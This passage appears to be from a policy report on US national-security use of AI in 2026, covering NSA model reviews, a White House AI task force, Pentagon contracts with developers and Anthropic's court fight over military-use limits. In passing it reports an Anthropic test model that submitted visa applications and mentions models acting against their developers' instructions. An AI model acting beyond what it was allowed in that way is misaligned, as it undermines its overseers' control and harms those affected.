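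Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. The agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and its codebreaking successes are among its best-kept secrets. If it found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for its own use, companies lost years in which they could have upgraded at a normal pace. There is no public evidence that it did. In 2014 Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who alleged that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software, for at least two years and had exploited it. The agency denied this.

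US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh keeping a flaw secret against getting it fixed. Soghoian thinks the process is biased towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If it does not, officials outside the intelligence agencies have no established forum in which to argue for disclosing such an attack. He wants outsiders to take part in these decisions because a weakness harms the whole economy.

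The December warning is evidence that the NSA did not mainly want to exploit the weaknesses, since it would then have had little reason to tell the world to stop using the affected methods. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. Soghoian, no admirer of the agency, calls the NSA the most useful source of technical information in the affair, well ahead of NIST.

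The warning does not remove the conflict, because many organisations will upgrade slowly and the NSA could still use an attack against them or on messages it has already recorded. The agency's advice is also harder to accept because documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that it had put hidden weaknesses into hardware and standards. Many cryptographers still distrust the NSA, but they do not have to rely on its assurances about the replacement. NIST chose the post-quantum standards in an open competition, and researchers around the world tried to break the candidates.

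### Unannounced reviews of new models

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally slows their release. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", without naming any. These may include Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials restricted in June. If officials also rejected models that outsiders had not yet heard of, the government has been using more power over releases than it has acknowledged.

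Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA director a formal role in deciding which models count as covered, but lets developers choose whether to participate. VandeHei does not identify a legal power behind any rejection, so officials may have objected and the companies given way. The NSA says publicly that it isn't slowing AI, which is hard to reconcile with his account unless he and the agency mean different things by "slowing."

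Announcing that the NSA had blocked a model would tell foreign spies that the developer has something worth stealing, and might show them which abilities worry the agency. But secret reviews leave a developer whose model has been held back with little chance to find out whether its competitors got the same treatment, and Congress cannot easily judge whether the reviews are any good. VandeHei found it puzzling that the administration keeps them hidden, although he called the cooperation between the government and the companies "smart, proactive thinking".

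VandeHei also wrote that only the NSA has the skills and staff to test top models for dangerous behaviour and deal with an encryption crisis. This is plausible for codebreaking but too strong for testing in general. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, and by his own account the developers reported their progress to CAISI as well as the NSA.

The NSA both reviews AI models and uses them. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the agency was pushing to adopt AI faster. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, promised that people would "double-, triple-check" the models' output and the agency's use of them for compliance with the law. A model that is unusually good at intelligence work could therefore be both a security problem for the NSA's reviewers and a useful tool for their colleagues.

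### The Super Intelligence Force

Intelligence officials have also gained a more public role in AI policy. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's office oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice, though this is his inference.

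The task force's other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Their job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, and to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations. Trump announced the task force days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which the industry would largely police itself. He has called the accord "morally binding".

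The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Counted from the meeting, the deadline falls on 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk:

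- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- "model control and accountability", which would include models that act against their developers' instructions

The same week, the four leaders told AI companies to report incidents promptly and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action" or a failure to take responsibility. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

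The demand was firmly worded, but the White House said participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report their training plans and test results. The task force is asking companies to report promptly what has gone wrong, which is more useful in an emergency, but so far they have no comparable legal duty to do so.

Michael will also have to decide what counts as an incident. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in encryption without any break-in, bypassed safeguard or model that acted against its instructions. A reporting system limited to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks would have missed their discovery, which led to the December warning.

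## The Pentagon's contracts with four AI developers

Emil Michael, who is to build the task force's reporting system, is also the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In that role, he oversees its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, which makes the Grok models. All four agreements date from the summer of 2025. Two years earlier, OpenAI and Google both had rules against much of the work the agreements cover.

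### How the developers' rules loosened

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 2024, when it removed the phrase from its policies. It kept a ban on using the models to develop weapons, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. In 2025, Google dropped a similar restriction, which it had adopted in 2018 after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The journalist Jack Poulson reports that Anthropic has collaborated with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023.

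OpenAI's old ban covered less than its wording suggested. The company was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a cyber-defence competition announced in 2023. The remaining ban on weapons also permits a lot of military work. In early 2026 the Pentagon selected a team that includes OpenAI for a $100 million prize challenge to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and the company considers this consistent with its policy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The argument is that a model that translates an order does not choose a target or fire at it. But if the drones are armed, every order to them would pass through the model, so whether the ban applies depends on whether the model counts as part of the weapon.

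With the broad bans gone, the limits on military work are mostly in individual contracts, which the public rarely sees.

### The 2025 agreements

The Pentagon announced the four agreements together on 14 July 2025, though OpenAI's had been public since June. Each is worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said the agreements were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the announcement did not specify any missions. The announcement also did not explain how officials had judged the models' reliability. Days before the announcement, an update had led Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler".

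All four contracts are "other transaction agreements" with two-year terms, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*. Congress lets the Pentagon use such agreements outside most of the ordinary purchasing rules, mainly to try out prototypes. They are quicker to sign, and they suit companies without the accounting systems that ordinary defence contracts require. If the Pentagon held a competition for the original agreement and the prototype succeeds, it can usually buy the product without holding another, so a small agreement can lead to a much larger one. But outsiders learn less about these agreements than about ordinary contracts, and Poulson complains of "crumbling public transparency".

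The $200 million figure is the most the Pentagon can spend under the agreement. It committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the start, about 1% of that limit. By the end of March 2026, HigherGov, a database of government contracts, listed a commitment one dollar higher and an end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The database may be missing later orders, especially classified ones, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has spent close to $200 million with OpenAI.

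### What the released documents contain

Most of what the public knows about the contracts' terms comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages about the four agreements and their amendments.

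The developers agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Much of the rest of the contracts concerns exchanging knowledge. The Pentagon can give the developers test data drawn from military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The developers brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and what they expect future models to do. They also take part in tabletop exercises, in which engineers and officials talk through an imagined crisis. Google has extra duties, including seminars on responsible AI and briefings on how adversaries use the technology.

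One purpose of the exchange is to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems", which goes further than selling the military a commercial product. A developer that receives test questions based on real missions can train its next model to do better on them, and the improvement may carry over to the version it sells to other customers.

The developers also advise the Pentagon on its strategy for adopting frontier models, so they help a customer decide how much of their own product to use. They must also forecast the risks of their upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks the developers' forecasts have relied on weak evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race, and she wants independent assessments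 instead. The Pentagon does have a reason to ask the developers, since nobody else knows as much about a model still in training. It could have CAISI check their forecasts, which would address part of her objection.

A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement extended the work to classified networks. It also provides for company engineers to work alongside government staff and help them use the system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each part of the world. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, described engineers as "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The clause allows such postings, but it is not evidence that any engineer has helped to pick a target, and the work could be routine, such as fixing a search tool.

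Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that another version of OpenAI's contract contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. There are ordinary reasons to want a low one. For example, an analyst translating messages about explosives needs a model that doesn't stop whenever a message mentions a bomb. But a model trained to refuse as rarely as possible may also comply with requests it should decline, and an overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish between warranted and unwarranted refusals.

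OpenAI denies that it agreed to this clause. It says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The clause is in a version of the contract labelled P00003, and both sides signed off on a version with the same label in a separate document dated 6 February. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first told the site that the released text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

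OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since two drafts can easily carry the same version number. It also confirms the more important fact that the Pentagon asked for the clause.

The government blacked out the descriptions of deliverables that later amendments added, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. That section might explain who monitors the model's use and what happens when something goes wrong. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but it is still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, where such a section would most likely be. Its absence so far could mean that those companies have weaker oversight.

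### How a model reaches a soldier

A soldier rarely deals with the developer directly. On a classified network, a language model usually passes through several organisations:

1. The developer trains the model and prepares a version for government use.
2. A cloud company runs it on computers approved for secret data.
3. An integrator connects it to the military's own data and to software that soldiers already use.
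4. The soldier types a request into that software.

The best-known integrator is Palantir, a data-analysis company that already had approval for classified work. Its Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's employees had protested against, shows many kinds of military data on one screen. An officer could ask, for example, which of last night's reports mention a damaged bridge. Software of this kind finds the reports, sends their text and the question to a language model, and displays the answer. The integrator's software therefore determines which data the model receives.

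Use of Maven has grown quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Some of them may not use its language models, since Maven also does other kinds of analysis. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

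Anthropic got onto classified networks before its rivals because it had agreed to combine its models with Palantir's technology. As of March 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI had the same kind of pilot agreement but were not yet on those networks, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer. Under the 2025 agreement, the Pentagon was also using Anthropic's models separately from Palantir to analyse images and other intelligence.

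The cloud company can be as important as the integrator. LexisNexis reports that OpenAI had to change its agreement with Microsoft before it could sell to national security customers through rival clouds, and that it has since formed a partnership with Amazon's cloud business. Even a developer with an excellent model needs a partner with approved computers, and only a few companies have them.

With so many organisations involved, it is hard to tell who knows what a model did. The soldier sees an answer but may not know which model wrote it. The integrator knows how its software uses the model, but Anthropic, as a developer, cannot see the requests.

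### GenAI.mil

Most people in the department encounter language models through GenAI.mil, a web portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for its roughly three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It handles unclassified work, including sensitive material that the department does not publish. Google's Gemini was the first model available on it.

On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that a version of ChatGPT would follow. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol before that version arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. Grok joined GenAI.mil the same day. Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to join, but the company's dispute with the Pentagon ended the plan.

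Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon intends to use the new ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. One suggested use is filling out travel forms. Hale (2026) found in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have also boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress. Congress uses those reports to help oversee the department, so a made-up figure in one could do more harm than a mistake on a travel form.

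The number of users has grown fast, though the official figures are not quite consistent. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when Trump's second term began, some of them with tools the military had built. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users in June 2026 and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 22 September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, again gave 1.7 million as the number who had ever used it. He counted about half a million of them as "power users", who seem to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's all-time total. Mazol may have been repeating the July count.

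The portal's large number of users does not show that it saves them much time, partly because some have been told to use it. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff may not bring work into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The rule was meant to make them learn to use AI, which is reasonable for a new tool, but it also raises the number of users.

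Another official, who pays for Claude at home, was much less satisfied and estimated that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil has no interface for connecting other programs to it and cannot work inside an email inbox or be used to build agents. The complaint about agents seems to conflict with the Pentagon's announcement in April that staff had used the portal to create 100,000 of them. The official and the Pentagon may mean different things by "agent". A chatbot with saved instructions for filling in a form is easy to make, but it does much less than a program that can open an inbox, find the form and send it.

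More features would require more computing power, which is already in short supply. "We don't have the capacity," Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the September conference where Mazol also spoke. Stanley wants to match the size of the model to the job, so that the most expensive model is not used for a travel form. Mazol plans to put frontier models on the networks for secret and top-secret information and into special access programmes, which have even tighter rules.

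### Reported use in operations

Officials acknowledge that troops use language models on Maven. Michael told reporters in September that "warfighters" there much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models, and found Grok faster than either. He was defending his decision to replace Anthropic, so his ranking is weak evidence of which models are better. But his remark is good evidence that people doing military work have used all three. He did not name an operation or describe what the models did.

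The evidence about the war with Iran is weaker but still fairly strong. Two people familiar with the technology told The New York Times, on condition of anonymity, that American forces were using Anthropic's models in the war. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used the models in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". The two newspapers' sources may have overlapped.

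It is much less clear what "target identification" meant in practice. A model might search images and messages and suggest a list of possible targets. It might also summarise what analysts had already written about a building they had chosen themselves. An error in either task could kill people, but suggesting targets gives the model far more influence over who is attacked. None of these accounts establishes which task was meant, or how carefully people checked the results.

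An American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, The Intercept reports. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. His answer is believable, but it leaves open whether a language model was involved. Only the military, and possibly its integrator, would have the records to answer that question.

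The claim that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, has the least support. It comes from press reports that relied on unnamed people, and The Intercept's account of the contracts contains nothing to confirm it. The reports are plausible because Claude was on classified networks by then, but the use they describe could be anything from summarising a weather forecast to finding Maduro.

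Reports about autonomous weapons are a separate matter. The fully autonomous drones that The New York Times described in August used machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips, and The Intercept's summary of the report does not mention a language model. The voice-controlled swarm that OpenAI is helping with is part of a prize competition and is not a deployed weapon.

### Who depends on whom

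The developers do not need the Pentagon's money very much. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025, according to TechSpot. Spread over two years, the full $200 million would have equaled 1% of that revenue. The $2 million on the public record equaled about two hours of revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI also offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), a price it would have been unlikely to set if it needed the income.

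The work can also help the developers win other business. LexisNexis notes that large companies often treat sensitive government contracts as a sign that a supplier is reliable. The briefings and test data also show a developer what the military wants before the military decides on a bigger purchase. Smaller contracts may follow too. According to HigherGov, US Cyber Command signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on its platform. That is more than the recorded spending on the frontier prototype. By then, OpenAI had recruited Paul Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command. Poulson asked the company what it had done about any real or apparent conflict of interest and got no reply.

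Michael admitted in September that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic. He was presumably talking about classified work, since Gemini was already on GenAI.mil. He reasoned that a different developer takes the lead every month or so, and a military tied to only one could be left with an inferior model.

By then about 90% of the classified work had moved to other developers' models, and the work on Maven had moved months earlier. So the Pentagon could replace a developer, but doing so completely took more than half a year, and it could turn to only a few other companies with frontier models. It has no comparable model of its own. With three suppliers it can bargain better and survive the loss of one, but it would still be in trouble if all three objected to the same use.

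Using several models also does little to reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. An official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning that it could switch suppliers easily. That may be true of the language models, which Maven can exchange for one another, but Maven itself would be much harder to replace because it holds the connections to the military's data and has taken over the work of many older systems. Each new model that the Pentagon adds to Maven also gives its staff another reason to keep using Palantir's software. Palantir's share of defence revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable contractors, according to the Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI*.

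## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

The Pentagon set out to replace Claude in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use the model for every lawful purpose. The company objected to two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Within a week of the refusal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

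### Two exceptions

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The D.C. Circuit describes such a weapon as one that identifies a military target, decides that the conditions for attacking it are met and launches the strike by itself. The company also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic knows better than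 the Pentagon how often Claude makes mistakes, so its view on weapons deserved some weight, but it has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told officials to put "any lawful use" into every department contract to buy AI services. *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the dispute, quotes his demand in the strategy for models "free from usage policy constraints". From then on, officials could accept Anthropic's exceptions only by departing from a department-wide rule.

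Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded draft clauses by email from early December to early March. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found these private talks consistently respectful. But the government later used two incidents from this period as part of its case.

Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control beyond its usage policy. The company may have thought it was being flexible, but an officer could reasonably be alarmed at having to call it in the middle of a battle.

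In the other incident, an Anthropic executive made a remark to a software supplier that Michael took as questioning Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

### The ultimatum and the ban

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

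Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They are not quite incompatible, because a military that depends on a supplier it cannot control might want either to compel the supplier or to get rid of it. But the threat to compel Anthropic suggests that Hegseth was not worried about sabotage, since forcing an untrustworthy company to supply a model would make sabotage more likely.

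Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The company had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media. He told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced that it would be designated a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

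Taken literally, Hegseth's order barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even to answer emails from civilian customers. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this part of the order, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

Civilian agencies acted quickly, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury, the State Department and the nuclear regulator also cut it off, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

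The legal paperwork came afterwards, with Michael finishing a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March and Hegseth signing findings under two statutes the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Taking Claude out

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, or until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Military contractors had to comply too. Most of the classified work had moved to other models by September, and officials expected to finish the move by October.

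Court rulings complicated the removal. On 26 March Lin suspended the presidential order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two findings, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other finding. The court weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military gets AI in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported that the administration was letting staff and contractors keep using Claude for the time being.

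The government may have had a practical reason to use Anthropic's model for another six months after calling it an unacceptable threat. The United States was at war with Iran, and pulling the model out of working systems overnight could have been more dangerous than leaving it in. Other agencies' behaviour is harder to explain. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would start new projects with a company it considered a potential saboteur.

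More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement.

### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to *Judge*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI accepted a clause much like the one Anthropic had rejected, with some added restrictions. The restrictions that refer to existing law and policy are binding, but they mostly forbid what was already forbidden. They would not have satisfied Anthropic, which objected that existing rules allowed too much surveillance.

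If OpenAI controls its own filters, as it claims, it is better able to enforce its limits than Anthropic would have been. Anthropic's terms were stricter, but it would have had to rely on officials or contractors to notice and report a breach.

It is unclear how much OpenAI could block with these filters, because the Pentagon could argue that blocking a lawful request broke OpenAI's promise to allow lawful uses. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI claims its protections exceed Anthropic's.

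Much less is known about Google and xAI, because The Intercept had not obtained their agreements for classified networks. Hegseth's January strategy required the lawful-use clause in all such contracts, and he told Amodei that the other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. This suggests that Google and xAI accepted the clause, though their agreements may also contain additional limits like OpenAI's. Some Google and OpenAI employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

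### Two statutes

Hegseth based his findings on two similarly worded laws. Congress passed the first version of 10 U.S.C. § 3252 after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that a globalised technology industry left the military open to attacks through its suppliers. The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to agencies across the government.

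| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| How | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
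| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which alone can review these findings |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Under either law, the secretary must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 also normally requires advance notice to the supplier, but the secretary can postpone it when the need is urgent.

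### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin, a district judge appointed by President Biden, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a company does not become an "adversary" by openly insisting on contract terms.

Lin also found very little evidence of a threat. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered that it has no access to the model after delivery. The government then stopped relying on the memo's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that, and that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides whether to install it.

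At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't check them as it would hardware. Nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram, and tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. The same is true of OpenAI's and Google's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

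The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth asserted that no milder measure would work, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered one. Department rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment of Anthropic, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with the company.

Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased. Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

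A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right with respect to the finding under § 4713, which Lin's ruling did not cover.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They read the 2018 definition as applying regardless of motive. In their view, to "manipulate" a product just means to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" a function means to decline to allow it. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes their conclusion in its commentary *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026): the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

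On that reading, the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude counted against the company, as did Claude's earlier refusals of government requests. The judges added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. They held that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

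Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by Republican president George H. W. Bush, dissented. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor definitely counts as a manipulator once it is willing and able to enforce contract limits that the department considers unreasonable.

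Each side can find some support in the text. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious code, which suggests that Congress meant hostile acts. But the list also includes "extract data," which need not be malicious, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs.

Henderson's reading has more sensible consequences than the majority's. Suppose the Pentagon buys translation software with a licence for 500 people, and the program locks out the 501st. The maker has set up the product to block a function, which fits the majority's definitions of "manipulate" and "deny". The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the maker was necessary for national security. That requirement would probably protect the maker here, but it offers less protection in a serious dispute, because courts defer to the department on security.

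The ruling also creates a risk for OpenAI. A filter that OpenAI runs during classified work can deny a function more directly than a clause in Anthropic's contract could. If the Pentagon objected to such a filter, it could use § 4713 against OpenAI too.

### Where the courts disagreed

The difference in wording explains much of the split. Anthropic is plainly "any person", but calling it "an adversary" requires an argument. "Subvert" is also much harder to read as neutral than "manipulate". Lin's case went beyond Pentagon purchasing too, because it included a government-wide ban and a boycott that nobody defended as lawful.

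The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which rests on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of military AI in January. The Pentagon acted only when he refused the clause. Lin noted that, in the same weeks, Hegseth first threatened the company after newspapers had reported the dispute, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement.

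The timing doesn't show whether the government excluded Anthropic for its speech or for refusing the contract, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Judge Lin required Anthropic to show only that speech was a substantial motive, after which the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

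The government hurt its own case in California by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin inferred that signing the clause would not have protected the company. That inference is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's conclusion that the dispute was essentially about a contract term. Most plausibly, the Pentagon stopped using Claude because of the contract, and the penalties went so much further because of anger at the company.

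The courts also differed on procedure. Lin saw no emergency that excused the lack of warning, while the D.C. Circuit thought prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough. Anthropic did get to object, but the Pentagon didn't issue its decision until early June, about three months after the exclusion took effect.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including its sales to civilian agencies and to the boot company. Both outcomes could change:

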